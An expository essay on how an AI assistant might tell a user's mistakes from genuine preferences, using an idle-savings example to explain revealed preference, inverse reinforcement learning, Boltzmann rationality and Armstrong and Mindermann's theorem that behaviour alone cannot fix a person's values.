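# When an assistant should treat a user's choices as errors rather than preferences

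## What it means to call a choice an error

A digital assistant can learn what its user wants by watching what the user chooses. But people also choose things by accident, out of confusion, or because they never got round to the alternative, and an assistant that treats every choice as a preference will mistake these for what the user wants. Suppose a user keeps $10,000 in a bank account that pays no interest when an account paying 4% a year is available. The assistant repeatedly offers to move the money, and the user declines each time, forgoing $400 a year in interest.

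At least six explanations fit the refusals:

- The user does not know the rate, having dismissed every offer unread.
- The user knows the rate but miscalculates, perhaps taking 4% of $10,000 to be $40.
- The user means to move the money and keeps putting it off.
- The user needs instant access to the cash, for a reason that the assistant cannot see.
- The user distrusts the bank that pays the higher rate.
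- The user does not care about $400.

The user's repeated refusals could have any of six causes, and the record of offers and refusals would be the same for each. Ignorance, bad arithmetic and procrastination look like errors, and if the assistant deferred to them, the user would be $400 poorer each year for nothing. A need for ready cash, distrust and indifference look like preferences, so an assistant that moved the money anyway would be working against the user.

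The example is realistic. Investment firm Apollo's note *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* compares the 0.1% that American checking accounts pay on average with the 3.3% to 5.0% that an AI assistant could find elsewhere. Three large US banks hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay nothing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, expects assistants with broad mandates to move idle cash to wherever it earns more. Some banks are trying to prevent this by rewriting their terms of service to stop agents such as Meta's Muse from acting on their own inside customers' accounts, according to Wright's *Blindsided by AI Agents, Big Banks Scramble to Beef Up Security* (2026). Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*,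 doubts that a mass movement of deposits will come soon, partly because of depositor inertia. But "inertia" only names the refusals and doesn't establish which of the six explanations is true.

### Why savers stay put

Research on savers suggests that no single explanation covers everyone. Adams, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure*, ran randomized trials with 124,000 savings account holders at five British institutions. Among other things, they told savers about a better account at their own bank. The only difference was that it paid more interest; the account number, branches and payment links stayed the same. This rules out most good reasons for refusing, such as distrust of an unfamiliar bank. Switching took an average of 15 minutes and would earn the saver an average of £123 in the first year, so someone who understood the offer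 and turned it down was valuing their time at nearly £500 an hour.

The average disclosure raised switching only from 8.7% to 9.5%. In a separate trial, a pre-filled form that needed only a signature raised it from 3% to 12%. The form changed neither the interest rate nor the options, so the extra savers who returned it had presumably been put off by paperwork, or the thought of it. Follow-up surveys pointed to inattention, savers' beliefs and a preference for features other than price. The journal version, *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2021), attributes the weak response mainly to pessimistic beliefs, which led savers to ignore the information.

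Other evidence is mixed. Anelli (2026), in *High street banks are cashing in on our fear of faff*, reports a survey in which 43% of UK savers had no plans to switch. Of those, 22% said they already had the best deal, and a larger share cited trust in their provider, which is at least a reason to stay. But Cirelli and Olafsson found that most households barely respond to gaps in interest rates, even when transfers are instant and free. Wealthy households respond about ten times as strongly as the average. They have more money at stake, so this need not mean that the others are confused, but the study's survey evidence also links responsiveness to financial literacy.

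### Revealed preference and its vocabulary

Economists usually begin from *revealed preference*, an idea from Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s that people's choices reveal what they prefer. On this view, someone who could have had 4% and kept 0% preferred, all things considered, to keep 0%. Taken strictly, the principle leaves no room for error, because whatever a person picks counts as best by that person's own standards. It is still attractive because choices are plentiful and observable, the chooser gives something up to make them, and an analyst who relies only on them does not have to decide what is good for other people.

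There are also practical reasons to infer people's preferences and not just record their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two fields that infer preferences from choices, explains that economists want to predict how people would respond to something nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Researchers therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut pollution.

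Engineers can train a machine to pursue a goal once they can express the goal as a number, but nobody knows how to do that for a well-cleaned table. It is easier to let the machine infer the goal from how people clean tables. The largest published application of this approach that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

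Both fields use three terms. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action a person takes in each situation, and watching their behaviour can reveal only this rule. In the savings example, the policy is "decline whenever the offer appears". A *reward function* scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. A *planner* maps the person's reward function to their policy, and it includes all their biases and limits. Given the same liking for money, a perfect planner produces a transfer to the 4% account, but a procrastinating planner can produce another refusal.

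*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy that earns the most reward. Copying this user's policy would be easier, but the copy would leave the $10,000 where it is without showing whether that is the right choice. To infer the reward function from the policy, the learner has to assume something about the planner, usually that it chooses well. Even then, Rawat and Rust note, several reward functions can account for the same behaviour, and an impossibility theorem shows that this ambiguity is much worse when the planner is also unknown.

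Nobody behaves like a perfect planner, so learning systems often assume a softer one. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, people choose better options more often, with random error whose size depends on one parameter, beta:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and the probabilities of all available actions add up to one. Suppose moving the money is worth $400 to the user, which is 4 in units of $100, and leaving it is worth 0. With β = 0.5, moving gets a weight of exp(2), about 7.39, and leaving gets exp(0), which is 1. The user therefore has a 7.39/8.39, or 88%, chance of moving the money and a 12% chance of leaving it. At β = 0 both actions are equally likely, and at β = 2 the user leaves the money about three times in ten thousand.

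### Three ways for a choice to fail

Boltzmann rationality allows for only one kind of error, a random slip. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what can go wrong by dividing a decision into characterization, judgment and optimization. Characterization means noticing that there is a decision to make, identifying the options and working out what each one leads to. Judgment provides the standard for comparing those consequences. Optimization means finding and choosing the option that does best by that standard.

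In symbols, a person chooses an option x from a set X. Given the information I, F(y | x, I) describes how likely each consequence y is if the person picks x (formally, it is a cumulative distribution), and u scores these prospects by the person's own objectives. The best choice solves

max over x in X of u(F(· | x, I))

In a *characterization failure*, the person has the wrong set of options or is wrong about what they lead to, and so works with some G instead of F. In a *judgment failure*, the person pursues an objective v instead of u. In an *optimization failure*, the person fails to choose the option that is best by the standard they are using.

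A user who wrongly thinks the 4% account locks money away for a year suffers from characterization failure. So does a user who expects to gain only $40, although that false belief comes from a miscalculation, and Bernheim and colleagues accept that optimization failures sometimes appear as false beliefs. Someone who understands all the accounts but considers only those at their own bank, to keep things simple, may have failed to optimize. A user who needs the cash, has good grounds for distrust, or is indifferent to $400 has made no error.

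Procrastination is harder to classify. The user may judge that moving the money is best but fail to do it. Or the user may place a very high value on avoiding a chore today, in which case calling the delay an error means claiming that this value is wrong.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove such a claim. Their example is the complaint that people drink too many sugary drinks because they put too little weight on health. One could support it by showing that drinkers care about their health but never think about it, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they misunderstand how those risks affect the length and quality of life. Any of these would be good evidence that people drink too much, but each is evidence of characterization failure, which means that people overlook or misunderstand consequences. A person with none of these problems knows everything relevant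 and still thinks the drink is worth it. There is no further fact to tell that person, and repeating consequences they already acknowledge doesn't show that they are wrong.

People sometimes seem to testify against their own objectives, as when a drinker says, "I wish I cared more about my health." This can sound to outsiders like an admission of bad judgment, but the drinker could equally be reporting a failure to act on an objective they already have. They could also have two conflicting objectives, and we can't tell from the testimony alone which of them is u. So the doubt remains, at least when the only evidence is what people do and what they know. In the savings example, if the user understands that staying costs $400 a year and doesn't mind, the assistant has no factual basis for calling the choice to stay an error.

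### Improvable choices and mistakes

For most purposes, Bernheim and colleagues use the term *improvable* instead of "mistake". A choice is improvable if someone with the chooser's information and objectives who optimized perfectly would choose differently. Every mistake is improvable, but some improvable choices are not mistakes, because thinking takes time and effort. Suppose comparing accounts properly would take the user a whole weekend that they would pay $500 to keep free. Forgoing the $400 is then sensible but still improvable, since someone who could make the comparison in seconds would move the money.

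An assistant may well be able to improve on many choices that were reasonable for the person who made them, so the fact that it would have chosen better is no evidence that the user made an error. A flawed decision also doesn't always produce a bad choice. A user who avoids an account paying 4% because they wrongly believe it is uninsured may still be right to avoid it if they need the cash within reach. But because the choice rests on a false belief, it isn't evidence of what the user wants.

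The definition also holds information fixed, which matters for the user who does not know the rate. If the offer was on the screen and the user misread it, someone with the same information would have done better. If nobody mentioned a 4% account, it is less clear that anyone in the user's position could have done better, and "uninformed" seems fairer than "mistaken". Either way, the assistant can tell the user the rate and see whether the choice changes. Other failures are much harder to detect, and experiments in the same paper found serious weaknesses in all three diagnostic methods tested.

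### Noise, changed tastes and hidden reasons

A slip of the finger on the "decline" button may look like an error of this kind, but it is noise. Such slips have no particular direction and tend to average out over many choices, whereas a false belief about the account biases every choice in the same direction. With the numbers used above, a Boltzmann-rational user leaves the money 12% of the time, so five independent refusals in a row would happen about once in 40,000 tries. After seeing five refusals, a learner using the formula would instead infer that this user doesn't value the $400. For any positive beta, the formula gives the highest probability to the most valuable option, so it treats an error someone makes every time as a preference.

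Randomness can also have lopsided effects. NBER's *Bank Competition and Inattentive Depositors* (2026), a digest of research on American savers, describes a model in which depositors alternate between "sleeping", when they do not consider changing banks, and "waking", when they do. The timing is random, but a sleeping depositor's money always stays where it is. The research also found that only 17% of account closures came from people who said they were switching banks for better terms.

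A user may reverse a choice because they have corrected an error or because their tastes have changed. Suppose the user accepts in June an offer they had refused every month since January. They may have finally noticed what the rate means, in which case the earlier refusals were errors. Or they may have liked having the cash in plain sight and no longer do, in which case refusing in January was right at the time. The January refusal was an error if the user would have accepted then with a correct understanding of the offer, and the reversal alone doesn't show whether they would have.

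A choice can also look like an error because the observer doesn't know the user's reasons. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the best policy almost always picks one action in each situation, yet the behaviour that researchers record looks random. Economists explain the discrepancy by assuming that people see more of their situation than the researcher does. Under a standard assumption about the hidden factors, this yields the same formula as Boltzmann rationality, which economists call the multinomial logit and machine learning researchers call the softmax. The 12% chance that the user leaves the money can therefore mean that the user makes a mistake 12% of the time, or that the user never makes a mistake but 12% of the time has a reason to keep the cash, such as a tax bill or a sick parent, that is missing from the assistant's data.

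## Why behaviour alone does not fix a person's values

A person's behaviour depends on both what they value and how they go about getting it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave a one-line proof that even complete knowledge of the behaviour isn't enough to work out the other two. They also argued, partly by proof and partly by conjecture, that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, although it solves similar problems in many other kinds of learning.

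The setup is generous to the observer. The person's world consists of states, actions and a rule giving the chance that each action in each state leads to each other state. The scores in a reward function R run from −1 to 1, and a policy π names exactly one action for each state. A planner p and a reward function R form a *decomposition* of the person's policy when

p(R) = π

The observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that will never arise. An assistant in this position could predict how its user would respond to an offer of 4% or 8%, in January or June, before or after a lesson on compound interest, so it would learn nothing more by watching the user or running experiments.

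Suppose the user declines the 4% account when the application form is blank, but accepts it when the form is pre-filled and needs only a signature. The trials by Adams and colleagues suggest that such savers exist. These choices alone don't establish that the user wants the interest and keeps putting off the paperwork, though most people would conclude this and may well be right.

### Every set of values fits

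According to Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. The user might like earning interest, dislike it, or care only about the colour of the bank's logo, and in each case some planner would lead them to refuse the blank form and accept the pre-filled one.

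Banning planners that ignore their input, because they seem like a cheat, would achieve little. Another planner could return π when given R and the best policy when given any other reward function. That planner uses its input, and it is perfectly rational about all values except this person's.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so under some reward function. Someone who assumes that the user is perfectly rational can therefore always find a reward function under which each refusal was right. The assumption would have fitted any other data just as well, so its fit with this data is no evidence that the user is rational.

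Researchers already knew that rewards are ambiguous even when the planner is known. Part of that ambiguity is harmless, and watching optimal behaviour in enough environments can remove the rest. In Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the observer has already seen all of the agent's behaviour, so further observation cannot remove the ambiguity. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is without a further premise.

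*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short argument for why more data can't help, based on two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same records but call for different actions. For example, two users might have matching records, but one would be better off if the assistant moved the money and the other would be worse off. Whatever method the assistant uses, it must treat the two alike, so its chances of acting rightly for each add up to at most one. It therefore goes wrong at least half the time for at least one of them, however long the records are. The assistant might still learn the user's preferences from some other kind of information. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *From Observation to Intervention* for users with one kind of fixed bias.

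### What guessing can cost

An assistant that can't learn its user's reward function could still try to limit the damage. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, showed that this achieves little in a similar problem. They studied machines whose reward signal may be wrong. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If the signal can be wrong in any way at all, the robot cannot tell whether it should stand in the shower or bake cakes.

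They measured the damage by *regret*, the value lost by a given reward function through not acting optimally. If V*(R) is the most that any policy can earn under R, and V(π, R) is what policy π earns, then

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann carry the bound over to the problem of inferring values. Here π is the policy that the assistant follows:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

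Whatever the assistant does, some reward function fits the user's behaviour and makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst loss any policy could incur.

The proof pairs each reward function with a reversed version that swaps good and bad. Both fit the evidence, and whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other. Its regrets under the two therefore add up to the gap between the best and the worst that any policy could do, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. In the savings example, suppose that either moving the money is worth $400 to the user and leaving it is worth nothing, or the reverse. An assistant that moves the money loses nothing in the first case and $400 in the second. One that tosses a coin loses $200 on average in both cases, and no strategy has a smaller worst-case loss.

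This bound covers every conceivable reward function, including ones nobody finds plausible. An assistant with good reason to think that few people would pay to avoid earning interest can expect to do much better than a coin toss, but that reason has to come from something other than the user's behaviour.

### Four explanations of the same two choices

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions that fit any policy. They call these degenerate because each puts all the information about the behaviour into one half of the pair and leaves the other half almost empty.

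The first combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The second combines an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The third combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, which returns the person's policy regardless of the reward function.

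The table applies all three to the savings example and adds the explanation most people would give, that the user wants the interest but puts off anything involving paperwork. In each pair of scores, the first is the value of accepting and the second is the value of declining.

| Decomposition | Blank form | Pre-filled form | Predicted behaviour | The user's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever the user does | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Declines, then accepts | None |
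| Anti-greedy planner, negated reward | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Declines, then accepts | Both choices |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Declines, then accepts | None |
| Procrastinating planner, reward for earning interest | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Declines, then accepts | Declining the blank form |

All four pairs predict the same behaviour, so no observation could favour one over another. But they differ on which choices were errors, and therefore on what the assistant should do. Under the greedy pair, the user is always right and the assistant should copy them. Under the anti-greedy pair, the user always chooses the opposite of what they want, so a helpful assistant would take the account when the form is blank and refuse it when the form is pre-filled. Under the indifferent pair, nothing the assistant does matters to the user. The procrastinating pair is the only one in which one choice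 is an error and the other is not.

The first three explanations are absurd, and nobody would deliberately build an assistant around them. But a learning system can't rule them out unless someone gives it a criterion for doing so, and the obvious candidate is a rule that favours simple explanations.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The theorem is one of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no method of learning or optimization succeeds in every conceivable situation. These theorems rarely worry anyone, because learners can favour simpler rules. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with any number, but people expect 10 because it follows from the simplest rule, and a machine can use the same principle. A reviewer who assessed a draft of the paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) thought that the No Free Lunch part added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues,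 and that the important new contribution was the claim that simplicity doesn't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because a program that prints it can't be much shorter than the record itself.

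The argument compares the complexity of a decomposition with that of the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the user's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Any decomposition can be turned into the policy by applying its planner to its reward function, and suppose the instruction to do this takes 50 bits. Then no decomposition can be shorter than 999,950 bits, or it would give a shorter program for the policy. The indifferent decomposition can be built by adding a reward function of zero, and an instruction to ignore it, to the program for the policy. If these additions take 100 bits, the indifferent decomposition is at most 1,000,100 bits long, which is within 150 bits of the shortest possible decomposition. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs need only a little more, since a short loop can find the highest or lowest score.

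These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" means the correct decomposition of this user and every other decomposition takes millions of characters. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann define a language as *c-reasonable* if the conversions between decompositions add at most c bits. They prove that in such a language each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest. They leave how small c should be to intuition, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

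The proof's dependence on language is a real gap, but exploiting it does little to solve the problem. A designer could choose a language in which "procrastination" was a basic term and "do the opposite of what you want" took pages to express. That would produce sensible decompositions, but the designer would have decided in advance what counts as a mistake.

#### A set of values and its opposite

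The most troubling rival to a sensible decomposition is its own negation. Define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then plans as p does. Give it the reversed reward function −R, and the two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

So if (p, R) fits the user's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), and in a c-reasonable language their complexities differ by at most c bits. In the savings example, negating the procrastinating pair gives a user who wants to avoid earning interest. This user is right to refuse the blank form but makes a mistake by accepting the pre-filled one. When there are only two options and no later consequences, negation always swaps mistakes and sound choices.

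The two minus signs make the description slightly longer than the original, but this depends on the language it is written in. Engineers often write goals as costs to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. In a language built for that convention, the natural way to describe someone who seeks interest is as a planner that minimizes costs, with a cost assigned to having no interest. An assistant that read the cost as a reward would get the user's values backwards.

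Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. The greedy pair is slow because it has to run the policy once for every available action, so one might also penalize running time. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair's penalty would stay as low as before, because its planner never uses the reward function. The other two pairs would also keep a low penalty if planners may read the reward function's code. Penalizing only complicated reward functions would favour the reward of zero, and penalizing only complicated planners would favour the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complicated would eliminate all three pairs, but a pair could then be indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest. Rohin Shah, who introduced one of Armstrong's posts on the subject, is more cautious, noting that the proof is specific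 to Kolmogorov complexity and considering it suggestive rather than conclusive about the techniques that machine learning engineers use to favour simple models.

### The unproved step

None of this shows that the reasonable decomposition, the one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is more complex than the degenerate ones. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each additional bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's prior probability. If the reasonable decomposition were the simplest by 20 bits, it would be about a million times more probable than its nearest rival.

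Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour is far from the simplest, but they don't prove it. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and anyone who had one would probably have already solved the problem of inferring values from behaviour. They offer three informal arguments instead.

First, human irrationality is complicated. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable decomposition of behaviour into values and biases would have to include the size of this effect, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and similar details for hundreds of other biases. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail, because they imply that the person is always right or always wrong.

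Second, judgements about rationality vary with the judge. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their answer after hearing an argument. So any division of a person's behaviour into errors and preferences contains information about the judge that the behaviour itself doesn't supply. Third, people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to extract values from behaviour.

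These arguments are weaker than the proofs. A complicated decomposition can still be the simplest explanation of equally complicated behaviour. If people's actions result from values passing through a flawed planner, the shortest program for a person's policy might compute those values and that planner. Each degenerate pair would then have to contain the same program plus a wrapper, and Occam's razor would correctly reject it. Extra information also doesn't always add complexity. The shortest program that prints the first million prime numbers contains a method for finding primes, which the printed list doesn't, but the program is far shorter than the list.

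The key question, then, is whether a short program could recover the facts about a person's biases from their policy. Nobody has found such a program, but researchers have never had a person's complete policy to test one on. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that the draft assumed without justification that no such program exists, but accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation. Their later version presents the assumption as a conjecture.

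The conjecture is probably true because brains did not need to evolve separate parts for values and planning. This has little to do with how many biases humans have. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes human decisions as the output of many interacting processes, and doubts that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. If he is right, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain no planner and no reward function, and any division into the two would be something we added.

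### Prediction is a different problem

Another objection is that the same argument would show simplicity to be useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but one could also construct degenerate explanations, such as a law that ignores the initial conditions and lists everything that happens.

Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of an engineer, who could use either general relativity or a rival theory with identical consequences. Decompositions that predict the same behaviour are not interchangeable for an assistant, because it uses the reward function to decide what to do, and two reward functions that predict identical refusals can lead it to opposite actions. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance*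 draws a related distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating people as having beliefs and desires because doing so predicts their behaviour, whereas an assistant attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy them.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates that person, mistakes included, so the usual engineering approach of making a model more accurate is not enough. To do better than the person, the assistant needs an account of which parts of the behaviour to discard, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

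#### Rewarding goals that explain a lot

Simplicity might be more useful if the test compared the complexity of a goal with that of the behaviour it explains. A table of a strong chess player's moves would be enormous, but the goal, "win the game", is short. The greedy pair fails this test because a reward function that lists everything the person does is about as long as the policy itself. One could therefore attribute a goal to someone only when every policy that serves the goal at least as well as theirs is much more complex than the goal and the beliefs behind it. Such measures can also account for how much computation is needed.

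This is a promising way to remove the worst decompositions, and it answers part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. But it works best for people who pursue their goals skilfully, and an assistant most needs to recognize goals that its user pursues badly. The policy "decline the blank form and accept the pre-filled one" is also so short that hardly any goal could be much shorter, so the test would need evidence from the rest of the user's life. Even then, observation couldn't confirm the test's assumption that people's values are whatever their behaviour promotes efficiently.

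### Words, brains and evolution

Asking the user does not by itself settle whether a choice is an error or a preference, because the answer is also behaviour. A complete policy covers everything a person does, so it already includes remarks such as "I keep meaning to move that money". Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that a machine could explain all such remarks as moves by a perfectly rational speaker, much as people discount the promises of a dishonest politician. The user may sincerely want to move the money, or may have found that this answer makes the assistant stop asking.

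Books about psychology contain a great deal of information about biases and preferences, but a machine has to know roughly what a preference is before it can read them as anything more than further examples of human behaviour. Armstrong thinks greater intelligence doesn't remove this difficulty, just as it wouldn't allow a machine to classify images correctly from wrong labels. A commenter on the post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, because some biases affect actions more than approval. That would provide useful evidence, but someone still has to decide that a person's approval is the better guide when the two conflict.

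Evidence about the brain can tell us more than behaviour alone, because two different mechanisms can produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose hand would lose only to one unlikely pair of cards. Her opponent, Bob, is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. Her values in the two cases are exact opposites, but her action is the same. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and this would tell us which outcome she wants.

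Seeing the program would settle this only if we knew which part was about cards and which was about Bob, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled in this way. In a companion post also titled *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that even a full wiring diagram leaves open which components to call beliefs, which to call preferences and which to treat as machinery for choosing actions. An earlier example from Armstrong has an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch may have overridden what the agent wanted, freed it to do what it wanted all along, or changed what it wants. We know the agent's entire algorithm, but that doesn't tell us which description is right. Some modest assumptions would help with brains, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, but we can't get them from the brain scan itself.

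Natural selection shaped the brain to do something in particular, so evolution might provide an independent standard for interpreting behaviour, but few people would want an assistant to use it. One commenter on that post argues that we should ask which reading of the switch fits the agent's evolutionary fitness. As Christiano notes, however, the best candidate for what the human brain optimizes is probably something like reproductive success. An assistant that accepted this standard would judge the savings account by its likely effect on how many grandchildren the user has.

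### Assumptions that people share

The most natural objection to this argument is that people can tell one another's mistakes from their preferences, at least roughly. If a friend walks into a glass door, we assume it was an accident. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. Since people can't have learned to separate error from preference by observation alone, they must also rely on assumptions about what counts as rational or valuable. Their judgments often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*.

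The reply explains how people can agree, but it doesn't show that they are right. It also explains why the problem looks easy. People understand each other partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and they do this so automatically that their assumptions are hard to notice, let alone write down as code. An assistant that reproduced these shared judgements would be a considerable achievement, but it would also reproduce their mistakes. People misread strangers more often than friends, and they disagree most about each other's choices in cases like procrastination, where an assistant would most need guidance.

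It is unclear how many assumptions a machine would need. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", are enough for the machine to make sense of everything humans have written about the subject. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for that, so the machine would handle the labelled cases correctly but go wrong as soon as it met something new. Armstrong thinks, for example, that the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a matter of taste.

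A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post thought that a little common sense would be enough. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich has chosen not to stab themselves, which rules out the anti-rational explanation and several others. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd explanation is easy to eliminate, but expected many slightly less absurd ones to replace it, until the designer had in effect written down the person's values by hand. The commenter replied that each example eliminates large numbers of bad explanations at once, so those that remain should be much safer on average. Neither had a worked-out list of constraints to test, and the theorem doesn't settle the disagreement because it implies only that some assumptions are needed, not how many.

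A crude assumption may be good enough for a narrow task. Christiano's example is driving, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He contrasts this with running a company or designing a city. Mathematical results also show how much one assumption can add to what an observer infers from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's regret becomes negligible over time, they can infer the learner's favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how the alternatives compare. If they assume Boltzmann rationality instead, how often the learner makes inferior choices gives information about the value of those choices, and the paper bounds the error in the inferred reward function.

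Assuming that people prefer more money to less when the alternatives are otherwise nearly the same rules out some of the four explanations of the user's choices. The pre-filled form needs only a signature, so the assumption eliminates any explanation in which the user gained nothing by accepting it or would have been better off declining. Those are the indifferent pair, the anti-greedy pair and the negated version of the procrastinating pair. The greedy pair survives because the blank form involves paperwork that the user may prefer to avoid even at a cost of $400 a year. The procrastinating pair also survives. These two pairs differ on whether refusing the blank form was a mistake, and choosing between them requires another assumption, such as that reluctance to do a chore today should count for less than what the user wants over the whole year.

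## Telling a bias from a false belief or a different situation

A user's choices don't determine their reward function, even if the assistant assumes it knows how the user plans. Suppose it assumes that the user is Boltzmann-rational and counts what each option leads to later as part of that option's value. Whether the user refuses an option still depends on what they value, what they believe, how patient they are and what their circumstances allow, and changing two of these at once can result in the same refusal.

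### Rewards that no choice can tell apart

Under the Boltzmann formula, behaviour depends only on how much better one option is than another in the same situation. If every option in a situation became worth $1,000 more, the user would choose as before. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this fact to describe all the reward functions that fit one policy. They differ by a change called *reward shaping*. Let s be the current situation, s′ the next one, and γ the *discount factor*, which is what $1 next year is worth to the person today. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and E its average over the situations that might come next. Then the reward function

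r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

leads to the same policy as r. What the person loses on leaving one situation, they get back on arriving in the next, so the additions cancel out along any sequence of choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the proof and adds the converse: for a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions that produce the same policy must differ in this way.

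Two savers, Carol and Dan, each have $10,000 earning nothing. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, and neither gets any value from leaving the money where it is.

| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the paperwork to move the money | −$100 | −$1,000 |
| Each later year in the 4% account | $400 | $500 |
| Taking the money out again | $0 | $1,000 |

Carol and Dan each gain $3,500 by moving the money for good. Carol gives up $100 for a stream of interest worth $3,600 today, and Dan gives up $1,000 for a stream worth $4,500. Once the money has moved, Dan values both keeping it there and taking it out at $1,000 more than Carol does, so they are equally likely to take it out. An observer therefore couldn't tell Carol from Dan using any record of their choices between these two accounts.

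Suppose a bank offers an account that pays 4% for one year and then returns the money automatically. Carol gains $260 by accepting, while Dan loses $550. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that different rewards can fit the same behaviour but predict different behaviour once the consequences of actions change. In their extreme case, each action is scored by the logarithm of its probability. For a user who moves the money 88% of the time, moving it scores −0.13 and leaving it scores −2.12. These scores fit the user's behaviour perfectly, but only by describing the user as someone who never thinks about the future.

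### Anchors and new environments

Economists usually remove this ambiguity by choosing an *anchor action* in each situation and assuming they know its reward. Kang proves that this works in three steps. First, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions gives the difference between their long-run values. Second, because the anchor's immediate reward is known, the rest of its long-run value must come from the future, which gives an equation for the value of every situation. Third, subtracting each action's future value from its long-run value leaves its immediate reward.

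John Rust's classic study of when to replace bus engines uses replacement as the anchor because the price of an engine is known. In a newer study of people reading serialized fiction, described by Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues assume that giving up on a story is worth zero.

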